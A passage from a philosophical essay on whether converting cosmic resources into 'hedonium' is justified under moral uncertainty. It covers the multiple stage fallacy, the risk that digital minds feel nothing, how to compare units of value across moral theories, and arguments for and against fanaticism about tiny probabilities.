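A critic of hedonium could make its chances look as poor as she liked by splitting the three conditions into many smaller ones. Yudkowsky warns against such arguments in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

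Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they multiply stages. First, they forget to use conditional probabilities, or they don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well. For example, if Trump had won most of the primaries, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so each new stage reduces the product even when it was almost certain to go well. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that such arguments may especially persuade people who have read about the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

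The third mistake could reverse the verdict on hedonium even against the bounded rival. If someone lists 24 things that must go right for hedonium to feel pleasure and gives each a seemingly generous 80%, the product is 0.47%, just below the 0.5% that hedonium needs. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the same effect with a claim whose correct probability is 90%. Someone who splits the claim into 24 parts, treats them as independent and gives each 95% gets about 29%. To get back to 90%, she would have to give each part about 99.6%, which sounds overconfident.

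The chain rule still holds, and a reply to that post jokingly calls the belief that it is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". If the design's theory of consciousness has a 60% chance of being true, and its theory of pleasure has a 50% chance given the first, then t is still 30%. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied stages all the time. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016) responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and had already made a simpler model that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed. Leaving out such steps seems better than giving up multiplication, because a long list of near-certainties adds little except opportunities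 for error.

The argument about hedonium has only three factors, so the problem is mild here. But 0.3 and 0.5 are the kind of middling numbers people choose when they have little idea, and it is hard to suppose the right things when choosing them. The people who build hedonium would be able to rearrange a solar system, so their science of consciousness might be much better than ours. Someone who took this into account might choose t = 0.6 and s = 0.9, for a product of 54%. Hedonium would then beat the linear pluralist's civilization by about 280.

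A supporter of hedonium can make the opposite mistake. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each of many routes to an outcome can make their total far too high. If each of 13 theories really contributes 1% to the chance that hedonium works, and she estimates each contribution at 3%, the total rises from 13% to 39%, almost enough to beat the linear pluralist view. An average like that of Shiller and colleagues gives some protection, because the weights on the theories must add up to 100%, but she can still be too optimistic about how hedonium would fare on each theory.

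### When the civilization is digital too

The comparison so far allows that hedonium might feel nothing but assumes that everyone in the flourishing civilization is conscious, which is unfair to hedonium. The assumption would be reasonable if the civilization's members were biological. But *Digital minds are most of what matters* argues that it is much easier to turn the resources of space into computing than into living organisms, so a large civilization might well consist of digital minds.

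Such a civilization might also contain no experience at all. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* describes a future that looks vibrant but consists mostly of "zombies", systems that act as if they had projects, joys and loves but feel nothing. According to the paper, this could happen if the public came to accept early digital companions as conscious before scientists knew whether they were. People would then find it hard to change their minds about their digital friends, and later designers might have little reason to build systems differently. *P-Zombie Universe* treats letting such beings fill the galaxy as an existential catastrophe.

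Suppose the members of the civilization have a 50% chance of being conscious and the civilization is worth nothing if they aren't. On the linear pluralist view, its expected value falls from 1,000 to 500, and the value of t × s at which hedonium breaks even falls from 40% to about 20%. If t × s is 15%, the civilization still has the higher expected value, but its lead shrinks from about 500 to about 100. If the chance that its members are conscious were below about 37%, hedonium would have the higher expected value.

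It matters where the 50% comes from. If it reflects doubt about whether *any* digital system can be conscious, and hedonium is digital too, then hedonium's 15% must already include the same doubt. If digital consciousness is impossible, both options are worthless and the choice makes no difference. If it is possible, the civilization is certain to be conscious and hedonium has a 30% chance of working, which has to be compared with the original 40%. A risk that both options share equally reduces what is at stake but can't change which option is better. The extra risk from leaving out memory, perception and most other contents of human minds does count against hedonium.

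A pluralist could also deny that a civilization of zombies would be worthless. Dung defends only the claim that consciousness matters morally, and leaves open whether other things matter too. If unfelt knowledge and achievement gave a zombie civilization a value of 400, the digital civilization's expected value would be 700 and hedonium's break-even point would be about 28%. Many pluralists would probably reject this, since friendship between beings that feel nothing hardly seems to be friendship. Another option is a biological civilization, which would avoid the risk of creating zombies but would probably support fewer lives. If it were worth less than 500 on the linear pluralist view, the digital civilization would still have the higher expected value.

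### One design or many

If nobody knows which theory of consciousness is true, it seems reckless to fill a cosmos with a single design. Suppose there are three incompatible theories, each with a 30% chance of being true given hedonism, and engineers have a 50% chance of meeting the conditions of whichever theory they design for. Each design works only if its theory is true. If all 1,000 blocks use one design, there is an 85% chance that every block feels nothing. If each design gets a third of the blocks, that chance falls to 55%.

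But the mix doesn't raise the average chance that a block works. It has a 45% chance of some success, but only a third of the blocks would then work, so the average is still 15%. Hedonism as defined here adds up pleasure without limit, so hedonium's expected value is 1,500 per block either way, and the civilization's lead over it stays the same. If the theories aren't equally credible, diversifying lowers the expected value. With designs that have a 15%, 10% and 5% chance of working, an equal mix averages 10%, or 1,000 per block. A hedonist who maximizes expected choiceworthiness should then put everything into the best design and accept an 85% chance of total failure.

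The mix would suit someone who thinks the total value of pleasure has a limit. Forethought notes that on bounded views, but not linear ones, a civilization can make up for using most of its resources badly if it gets things right often enough. If a third of the blocks were enough to reach the limit, diversifying would raise the chance of reaching it from 15% to 45%. But a hedonist who accepts such a limit can no longer appeal to the ever-growing stakes that let hedonism outweigh rival theories that are bounded.

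A hedonist might do better with one design that meets the conditions of all three theories. Every block would then have a 45% chance of working. The extra machinery would use resources that could have produced pleasure. If it reduced hedonium's value by a tenth, the expected value per block would be 0.45 × 9,000 = 4,050, just enough to make hedonium a better choice than the linear pluralist's civilization at 20% credence in hedonism. If it reduced the value by half, the figure would be 2,250, which is better than 1,500 but still not enough. Some theories can't share a design, since no digital machine could satisfy a theory on which consciousness requires living tissue.

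## Whether hedonism and its rivals share a unit of value

Even if hedonium were certain to feel as good as its makers intended, the case for it would depend on how large hedonist value is relative to pluralist value. The break-even credences of 9.1% and 0.1% hold only if ordinary contented lives are worth the same on every theory. Other assumptions seem about as natural and give very different break-even credences.

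### Three ways to match the units

Hedonism and the linear pluralist view both give lifeless matter a value of 0, so we can measure every other outcome from that point. We match the two theories on an outcome by rescaling one until both give that outcome the same value. In the table, we rescale only hedonism, so the pluralist stakes are always 999.

| Outcome with the same value on both theories | Hedonist values multiplied by | Hedonist stakes | Break-even credence in hedonism |
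|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contented lives | 1 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Varied flourishing civilization | 100 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Hedonium | 1/10,000 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

All three rows describe the same two theories, but the choice of scale changes what someone should do. If she has 5% credence in hedonism, she should build the civilization if she scales the theories to agree on the value of ordinary lives, and make hedonium if she scales them to agree on the value of the civilization. If she scales them to agree on the value of hedonium, she should build the civilization even if she is 95% sure of hedonism.

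This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double your amount or half of it, which averages 1.25 times your amount, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat your amount as a fixed unit, when it is a larger sum if the other envelope holds half as much than if it holds double.

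Someone with 10% credence in hedonism can make the same mistake about the solar system. A solar system of hedonium is worth 1,000 civilizations on hedonism and a thousandth of one on the linear pluralist view, so on average it seems to be worth about 100 civilizations. By the same method, the civilization seems to be worth about 900 solar systems of hedonium.

Brian Tomasik describes the moral version in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Carl Shulman, who coined "hedonium", suggested the comparison to him. In Tomasik's example, we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and an elephant's brain has a quarter as many neurons as a human's. We are unsure whether to count all animals equally or by brain size. If we fix the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25.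 If we fix the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25.

Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we value a certain kind of brain activity, know how much of it a happy human has, and are unsure only how much two happy elephants have. The human amount is then a real quantity that stays the same whatever we learn about elephants, so we should use it as the unit. When the uncertainty is moral, no such quantity connects the two views. If we multiply every value on the brain-size view by 1,000, that view still recommends the same actions, but the human now has the higher expected value, 500.5 to the elephants' 251.

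The problem also affects how grantmakers divide money between humans and chickens, which Karnofsky (2018) discusses in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*. Suppose that improving a human life has a fixed value, and that improving a chicken's life is worth more than 1% of that on one view and nothing on the other. A grantmaker with even 10% credence in the first view would then probably spend a great deal of money on chickens. If we fix the value of improving a chicken's life instead, improving a human life is worth less than 100 times as much on the first view and astronomically more on the second, so a grantmaker with 10% credence in the second view would act almost as if certain of it. Karnofsky finds the first method more intuitive but sees no clear principle for choosing it.

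### The case against any common unit

Greaves and Ord cite Hudson, Gracely and Broome as sceptics who deny that there is a correct way to compare units of value between moral theories. The sceptics worry that nothing in a moral theory fixes how its unit compares with another theory's.

MacAskill and colleagues give the most general form of this argument, which starts from the meaning of differences in value. On one standard account, these differences describe how a theory ranks gambles. On hedonism, a guaranteed civilization is exactly as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of hedonium, with lifeless matter otherwise. On the linear pluralist view, guaranteed hedonium is as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of the civilization. These facts fix all the ratios within each theory. But if a theory's values only describe how it ranks gambles, its unit is arbitrary, and it makes no sense to ask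 whether hedonism's unit is bigger than pluralism's.

Hedden adds that letting one theory overpower another can lead to absurd results. If a unit counts equally on the total and average views, someone should halve average happiness to raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this kind of argument about an empirical hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any expected value calculation, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would have been less bad.

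Some comparisons between moral theories seem easy. If two utilitarians agree about everything that affects humans, but only one also counts animals, saving a human life seems obviously worth the same on both views. People also say things like "Laura used to think stealing from big companies was mildly wrong, but now she thinks it's outrageous", and everyone understands them. A sceptic could answer that such remarks are only about where an action ranks among other wrongs, but then it would be hard to explain why a small chance of a grave wrong seems to matter more than a large chance of a trivial one.

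Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* argues that even if some pairs of moral theories are incomparable, others may not be. Someone who is certain which moral theory is true may still be unable to weigh defending their country against caring for a sick relative, but that is no reason for investors to stop comparing expected returns. Sceptics therefore have to argue against comparability one pair of theories at a time. This is hard to do for hedonism and pluralism because most pluralists agree that pleasure is good.

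### Comparing theories by what they share

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both suggested looking for outcomes on which two theories agree. In Sepielli's version, if the theories agree on the ratios between the differences in value among some outcomes, we treat each difference as the same size in both theories.

Hedonism and the bounded rival pass this test. Both assign 0 to lifeless matter, 1 to ordinary lives and 10 to the civilization, so matching them on ordinary lives gives the same break-even credence, 0.1%, as matching them on the civilization. The linear pluralist view fails the test when paired with hedonism. Under hedonism, the step from ordinary lives to the civilization is nine times as large as the step from lifeless matter to ordinary lives, but under the linear pluralist view it is 999 times as large.

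Even passing the test may not be enough, because two theories can agree on several comparisons that give different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose that under utilitarianism the value of a life is the number of years lived, and under prioritarianism it is the square root of that number. Two 16-year-olds will each live nine more years if saved. On both theories, saving the second adds as much value as saving the first. That value is 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit would equal nine utilitarian units. If both people are 64, the theories still agree that saving each adds the same value, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli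 gave up the proposal because of such cases.

Tarsney matches theories on a kind of good that both recognize, and his main example is close to the choice about hedonium. Clara is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good too. A "hedon" is a unit of pleasure, and an "aestheton" is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value. If Clara's credence in hedonism is p, the expected value of an option is

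EV = hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Pleasure counts in full because Clara has no doubts about it, and she discounts beauty by the chance that it is worthless.

The method can also connect theories that have no goods in common. Suppose someone is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only knowledge matters, or both do, but knows how she would trade one for the other if both mattered. The third theory then gives her an exchange rate between the first two.

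Hedonism and a rival theory can be matched on the value of pleasure only if they really agree about it. Tarsney imagines that Clara believes in hedonism only on the assumption that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If there are none, she thinks, morality is just the pursuit of whatever people happen to value, including pleasure, beauty and friendship. So she has no obvious reason to think that pleasure is equally valuable in both cases.

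MacAskill and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose a hedon is worth one unit of knowledge on a first theory, a unit of knowledge is worth one aestheton on a second, and an aestheton is worth two hedons on a third. If each good has the same value on every theory that recognizes it, a hedon is worth two hedons. Tarsney answers that goods keep their value across theories only by default, and that someone with these beliefs needs an explanation of why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that anyone needs to have beliefs about such comparisons. Their reply seems right if the aim is to say what makes a comparison true, but Tarsney's default looks sensible as advice for someone who already thinks that pleasure is good for the same reason on the theories being compared.

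### A scale that all theories share

MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons of choiceworthiness between theories are true because choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. We can ask whether one physical theory assigns an object more mass than another theory does. We also seem able to imagine a world where everything has twice as much mass but the ratios are the same. That makes sense if each object has its own amount of mass, but not if mass is only a matter of how objects compare with one another. They argue that each option would likewise have a certain amount of choiceworthiness if a given theory were true, and that we can compare this with the amount it would have if a different theory were true.

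On this account, two theories can match in every ranking and every ratio and still differ in how much everything matters. The one with the higher stakes is an "amplified" version of the other. For example, a woman might think her friends' welfare counts for more than strangers' because friendship gives it extra value, and then come to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. If she decides that friendship adds nothing, her friends' welfare matters less than she thought, and disappointment would be fitting. If she instead decides that she has a kind of kinship with everyone, strangers' welfare matters more than she thought, and wonder would be fitting. Both conclusions support the same actions, but in reaching the second she comes to believe the version with higher stakes.

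A pluralist can become a hedonist in two ways. She might keep her view of how much pleasure is worth and decide that friendship and knowledge have no value beyond the pleasure they bring. Or she might keep her view of how much the civilization is worth and decide that all of its value comes from pleasure. In the running example, the second change makes each unit of pleasure worth 100 times as much as the first does, and lowers the break-even credence from 9.1% to 0.1%.

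The same thing happens with ordinary choices. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who is unsure whether animal welfare matters as much as human welfare or, as on common-sense morality, only a ten-thousandth as much. In their illustrative numbers, eating chicken is better than eating a vegetarian meal by 89 on the common-sense view. If equality means that animals matter as much as humans are usually thought to, eating chicken is worse by 9,910, and a 0.9% credence in equality is enough to rule out the chicken. If equality means that humans matter as little as animals are usually thought to, eating chicken is worse by only 0.991, and ruling it out takes a 98.9% credence in equality.

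They conclude that we should divide our credence among the amplifications, using intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics. But the result depends on which theory's values are held fixed. Suppose someone holds the pluralist's values fixed and divides her credence in hedonism equally among the three versions in the table. The average multiplier is about 34, almost all of it from the version with the highest stakes, and the break-even credence is 0.3%. If she instead holds hedonism fixed and divides her credence in pluralism equally among the three corresponding versions, the break-even credence is 99.7%. Averaging over units therefore brings back the two-envelopes problem unless she already knows which theory's values to hold fixed. A universal scale would mean that there is a fact about which to hold fixed, but she couldn't learn that fact just from knowing that the scale exists.

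In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it plausible up to a point that someone with credence in two versions of a moral theory should mostly follow the one with higher stakes. But he warns that doing so may be fanatical if her credence in that version is very small.

### Changing one's mind as little as possible

Constructivists explain these comparisons without appealing to the scale. They think a comparison is true because a morally uncertain person would reach it if she deliberated well. Good deliberation follows general norms for belief, such as preferring simple, coherent views and not changing one's mind more than necessary. In particular, she should not assume without explanation that she has badly misjudged her everyday reasons.

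Someone undecided between the total view and the view that only existing people count has reasons to help existing people on both views. On the total view, she also has reasons to create happy people. The smallest change of mind from one view to the other would leave her reasons to help existing people as strong as before, so more is at stake on the total view. The comparison is less clear if her alternative to the total view is Kantian, because changing her mind might then mean she had been wrong about why she should help anyone.

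This approach gives a strong reason not to match on hedonium. If a pluralist did so and hedonism were true, the pleasures of ordinary lives would matter only a ten-thousandth as much as she had thought, and the arguments for hedonism give no reason to expect so large an error. Matching on the civilization is also hard to justify, because it implies that she had undervalued ordinary lives a hundredfold. Matching on ordinary lives has neither implication.

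Two people with the same credences in the same theories could reach different decisions about hedonium because they came to take hedonism seriously for different reasons. Sinhababu's argument that only our beliefs about pleasure come from a reliable source would explain why someone had overrated friendship, but it gives her no reason to change her mind about pleasure. Someone who suspects that everything she loved about friendship was a subtle kind of pleasure has some reason to raise the value she places on pleasure instead. A constructivist can accept that these differences affect the decision, but this is uncomfortable if the decision affects billions of galaxies and every being that might live in them.

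### Fixing the unit on human experience

One proposed solution to Karnofsky's problem is to measure everything against human experience. People know directly how bad their own pain is, and learning about its causes doesn't change that, just as water didn't become less important when chemists discovered that it was H₂O. Theories of consciousness try to explain experiences whose value we already appreciate, so the question about chickens is how much they have of whatever we have. That question is factual, like the question about brain activity that Tomasik thinks we can answer. We can therefore fix the value of human welfare and average over what chickens might feel.

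This seems convincing for pleasure. It also supports treating doubts about whether hedonium would feel anything as ordinary uncertainty. If we measure hedonium's pleasure in units of human pleasure, we can multiply the value it would have if it felt pleasure by the chance that it would.

The proposal has an awkward result if intelligent aliens measure everything against *their* suffering. Even if we and they agreed on every fact we could share, each side could give the other more weight than the other gives itself. Someone who didn't yet know which species she belonged to could foresee that both sides would make sacrifices to help each other at a net loss. Defenders of the proposal answer that each side knows what its own suffering feels like, which the other can't know, and that the two could trade to avoid the loss.

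Measuring value against human experience is a much weaker solution when the uncertainty is about which human goods matter. Suppose that satisfying a certain desire is equally likely to be worth twice as much as a certain pleasure or half as much. Whichever value we hold fixed, the other is 1.25 times as large on average. Both goods are part of human experience, so this solution doesn't determine which value to hold fixed.

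A pluralist could say she knows the value of friendship as directly as the value of pleasure. On hedonism, friendship is worth only the pleasure it brings. If she holds the value of friendship fixed, each unit of that pleasure has to be worth more on hedonism, and the break-even credence falls. If she holds the value of pleasure fixed, friendship is worth less on hedonism than she thought. The proposal's fallback is to do the calculation separately for each candidate unit and settle disagreements with something like a moral parliament, which Tomasik also prefers.

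### One unit of pleasure

The most natural unit for a hedonist and a pluralist to share is still a unit of pleasure, and it suits additive pluralists best, since they value pleasure at the hedonist's rate. In the running example, the civilization contains 10 units of pleasure and, on this view, 990 units of other goods. Hedonium contains 10,000 units of pleasure and nothing else. With Clara's formula and a credence of p in hedonism, the expected values are

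civilization: 10 + 990 × (1 − p)

hedonium: 10,000

Making hedonium has the higher expected choiceworthiness whatever one's credence p in hedonism. Even someone with no credence in hedonism should make it, because the civilization is then worth only 1,000, less than the hedonium. A pluralist view is easier to compare with hedonism the more similarly it counts pleasure, but the two views then have less to disagree about.

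Whether additive pluralism favors hedonium depends on how much the civilization's other goods are worth. If they were worth 20,000 instead of 990, the break-even credence in hedonism would be about 50%. But an additive pluralist would prefer the civilization only if those goods were worth at least 999 times as much as the pleasure it contains. The civilization would need either an enormous amount of friendship and knowledge, or for each unit of them to be worth far more than most people's everyday choices suggest. An additive pluralist would also want to add other goods to hedonium where this sacrificed little pleasure. Someone with 20% credence in hedonism should give up as much as 0.8 units of pleasure to add one unit of beauty.

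Credence in additive pluralism can therefore matter more than credence in hedonism. Suppose someone has credences of 3% in hedonism, 10% in additive pluralism and 87% in the linear pluralist view, and matches the three theories as in the first row of the table. Making hedonium then has an expected gain of about 300 under hedonism and 900 under additive pluralism, and an expected loss of about 869 under the linear pluralist view, so she should make it. If she moved the 10% to the linear pluralist view, she should build the civilization instead.

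A pluralist who wants to oppose hedonium strongly without giving other goods such enormous weight has to deny that pleasure keeps adding value at the same rate. One way is to cap how much value pleasure can contribute. A cap for each life would not be enough, because the makers of hedonium could spread the pleasure over more minds. A cap for the whole universe would solve this problem, but distant civilizations might already have reached it, and then making someone on Earth happier would add no value.

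Below the cap, though, a unit of pleasure can have the same value on both theories, so the match is clear. It needn't be the same as matching on ordinary lives, because a pluralist thinks that ordinary lives also contain friendship and knowledge. If pleasure accounts for a share s of the value of an ordinary life on the linear pluralist view, matching on pleasure multiplies all that view's values by 1/s, and the break-even credence is

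p = 1 / (1 + 10s)

This gives 9.1% if pleasure accounts for all the value of an ordinary life, 23.1% if it accounts for a third, and 50% if it accounts for a tenth.

The other way is to say that the value of pleasure depends on the life it belongs to. The product view that Forethought describes is an example. Suppose we multiply the amount of pleasure by a factor for everything else in a life. The linear pluralist's numbers fit this exactly if the factor is 1 for ordinary lives, 100 for the civilization and 1/10,000 for hedonium:

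| | Units of pleasure | Factor for the wider life | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contented lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Varied flourishing civilization | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hedonium | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 |

On this view, a unit of pleasure has no single value. The break-even credence is 9.1% if we match on a unit in an ordinary life, 0.1% if we match on a unit in the civilization, and 99.9% if we match on a unit in hedonium. So for one of the views most opposed to hedonium, matching on pleasure just raises the original question again.

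### What could settle the unit

Ross also suggested starting from a judgement about what it would be rational to do and working out the unit from that. For example, if we are sure that a person with 20% credence in hedonism should build the civilization, we can infer that the linear pluralist stakes are at least a quarter of the hedonist stakes. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation, because we normally assess the stakes first and use them to judge what to do. Ross's method is especially unhelpful here, since we needed the unit to decide whether to make hedonium.

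The best reason for choosing one unit over another seems to be that our judgements about pleasure come from human lives. Nobody has experienced hedonium or lived in an ideal galactic civilization, so we have little basis for assuming that two theories agree about the value of either. For the product view, this favours a unit of pleasure in an ordinary life, which gives a break-even credence of 9.1%. For a capped view, the break-even credence depends on how much of an ordinary life's value comes from pleasure.

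That might be precise enough. Tarsney describes someone undecided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of those above it. She may not know whether the second theory gives more weight to the badly off or less weight to everyone else. But a benefit to the badly off is plausibly worth between one and two times as much on that theory as on utilitarianism, and this range is enough to settle many choices. A similar range could help with hedonium. If pleasure accounts for between a tenth and all of the value of an ordinary life, the break-even credence against the linear pluralist view lies between 9.1% and 50%. Someone with 5% credence in hedonism should then build the civilization, and someone with 60% should make hedonium. For someone with 20%, the answer depends on pleasure's actual share of that value, which she doesn't know.

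If she can compare only some of her theories, Tarsney suggests two stages. She first weighs the theories she can compare with one another, then uses some other rule, such as following the most credible group. Suppose she has credences of 15% in hedonism, 40% in additive pluralism and 45% in the product view, and thinks she can compare only the first two. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow the product view and build the civilization. If she follows the most credible group instead, the additive theories have 55% between them and she should make hedonium.

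Some people may have no way to set a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but who is certain that if both do, no amount of one is better than, worse than or equal to any amount of the other. It would be strange if the two became comparable just because they belonged to different theories. If she thinks the same about pleasure and friendship, she isn't making a mistake by having no exchange rate between a theory on which only pleasure matters and one on which only friendship does. She then can't use expected choiceworthiness to evaluate hedonium, however much value hedonism assigns to it, and has to use a method that needs no common unit, such as one that gives each theory an equal say or one based on bargaining.

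## Whether small credences in vast stakes should decide

Someone who can compare hedonism with its rivals may still not want hedonism to decide what she does. If she thinks it is almost certainly false, it can seem like falling for a trick to make hedonium because so much would be at stake if it were true. Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it lets options with tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate.

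### Pascal's mugger

The standard example is from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magical powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. But he maximizes expected value, and each happy day is worth as much to him as the last. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

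Pascal does better against the mugger's earlier, non-magical offer. He thinks there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would repay him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much. A critic of hedonium can similarly argue that if a supporter raises its value from 10,000 to 10 million, the new figure should seem less likely to be right. This defence works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the value rises, and the mugger gets around it by claiming magical powers that would make any reward equally easy to provide.

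A 10% credence in hedonism is far higher than Pascal's credence in the mugger. Nobody would call a doctor fanatical for treating a dangerous illness that a patient had a 10% chance of having. Even the 3% credence from the earlier example, which also allowed for doubts about the design, is an ordinary risk. But expected choiceworthiness can also favour hedonium at far lower credences, as the table shows. Its figures assume that hedonium works, that ordinary lives set the common unit, and that the bounded rival's limit is 10 for the whole cosmos.

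| Resources | Break-even credence against the linear pluralist view | Break-even credence against the bounded rival |
|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 9.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 solar systems | 9.1% | 1 in a million |
| 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion solar systems each | 9.1% | 1 in 2 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is about 200 million times smaller than Pascal's credence in the mugger. So the charge of fanaticism is weak when the main rival is linear and strong when it is bounded. Someone with a 3% credence who makes hedonium is not acting on a tiny probability. But if she does it because she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she is committed to doing the same for the whole cosmos at a credence of one in a septillion (10²⁴). A rule to act on a 3% credence but ignore one in a septillion would avoid this commitment, but such rules have serious problems.

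### The price of refusing long shots

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept fanaticism, defined as the view that for any benefit v and any probability ε above zero, there is a finite benefit V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain.

His main example resembles the choice about hedonium. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making it possible to run infinitely many blissful simulated lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the bed nets, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance.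 In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

The first argument for fanaticism takes many small steps. In Beckstead and Thomas's version (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023), you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, your ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

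There are only three ways to respond. You can be "reckless" and agree that the last ticket is better than the first, which is essentially fanaticism. You can be "timid" and hold that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson thinks that someone could live with refusing one of the devil's trades, so he offers stronger arguments, one of which concerns scale. Suppose someone would never give up a certainty of saving 100 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any larger number. If she would give up a certainty of saving *one* life for such a chance, given a large enough number, she takes a gamble that she would refuse if all the numbers of lives were multiplied by 100. That is odd if every life matters equally. If she wouldn't,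 and would also refuse to give up any smaller benefit, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, where she must judge that saving any number of lives at the lower one is no better than the slightest benefit at the higher one.

Another argument concerns uncertainty about the distant past. Suppose that someone is extremely uncertain how much value ancient Egypt contained, and that very high and very low amounts are not too improbable. She can add a modest v to the world's total value for certain, or take a tiny chance ε of adding an enormous V. For any level that the total might reach, the safe option makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall short by v or less. The long shot makes the difference only if it pays off and the total would otherwise fall short by V or less. If her uncertainty is wide enough,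 the long shot is more likely to make the difference. It then gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching some, so it is the better option on a principle that almost everyone accepts. An opponent of fanaticism who would take the safe option if she knew how much value ancient Egypt contained should therefore take the long shot when she is this uncertain, even though nothing she does can change that value and it seems that it shouldn't affect which option is better.

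Wilkinson then moves the example to the Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists know less. In this version, years of digging would tell her exactly how much value it contained. Whatever she found, she would conclude that the long shot was no better than the safe option. Yet until she digs, she has to rate the long shot higher, even though she already knows she will change her mind.

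In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) considers this argument alongside a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. They argue that if total value has an upper limit, how much good we can do here depends, strangely, on how well things have gone at distant places and times, even in remote galaxies. The bounded rival avoids this by limiting only the difference that humans can make, but such limits can favour an option that is less likely to reach any given level of value.

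Even a limit on value doesn't rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that past generations also lived well. Its citizens can either give everyone a modest benefit or choose an option that helps only a few people, and only if a conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the limit, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. A view with such a limit may therefore favour betting on the conspiracy theory.

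In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are appealing but untenable in their full generality. But fanaticism has problems too. One is the St Petersburg gamble, which has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than anything it could pay. Someone who accepted this would want to exchange whatever she won for a new gamble of the same kind. Beckstead and Thomas, who describe this gamble, argue that every reckless view leads to some puzzle like it unless the view violates an even more compelling principle, and they endorse neither side.

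Another objection to long shots, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that people live only once and may never get enough tries for one to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the *world* goes depends on countless choices by different agents, so fanatical choices would pay off eventually. This reply is weaker if humanity makes a single decision about every galaxy it can reach, because it would then depend on civilizations elsewhere making similar choices. Wilkinson finds that plausible because he thinks the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers.

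### Limits on value and utility

Wilkinson assumes that the total view is true and that only the facts are uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral uncertainty. According to Baker, they acknowledge that fanaticism is a problem for maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but expect the best solution for uncertainty about facts to work for moral uncertainty too. If so, fanaticism is a general problem for decision theory and no special reason to reject their rule. Baker tests this claim by applying the leading solutions to moral uncertainty.

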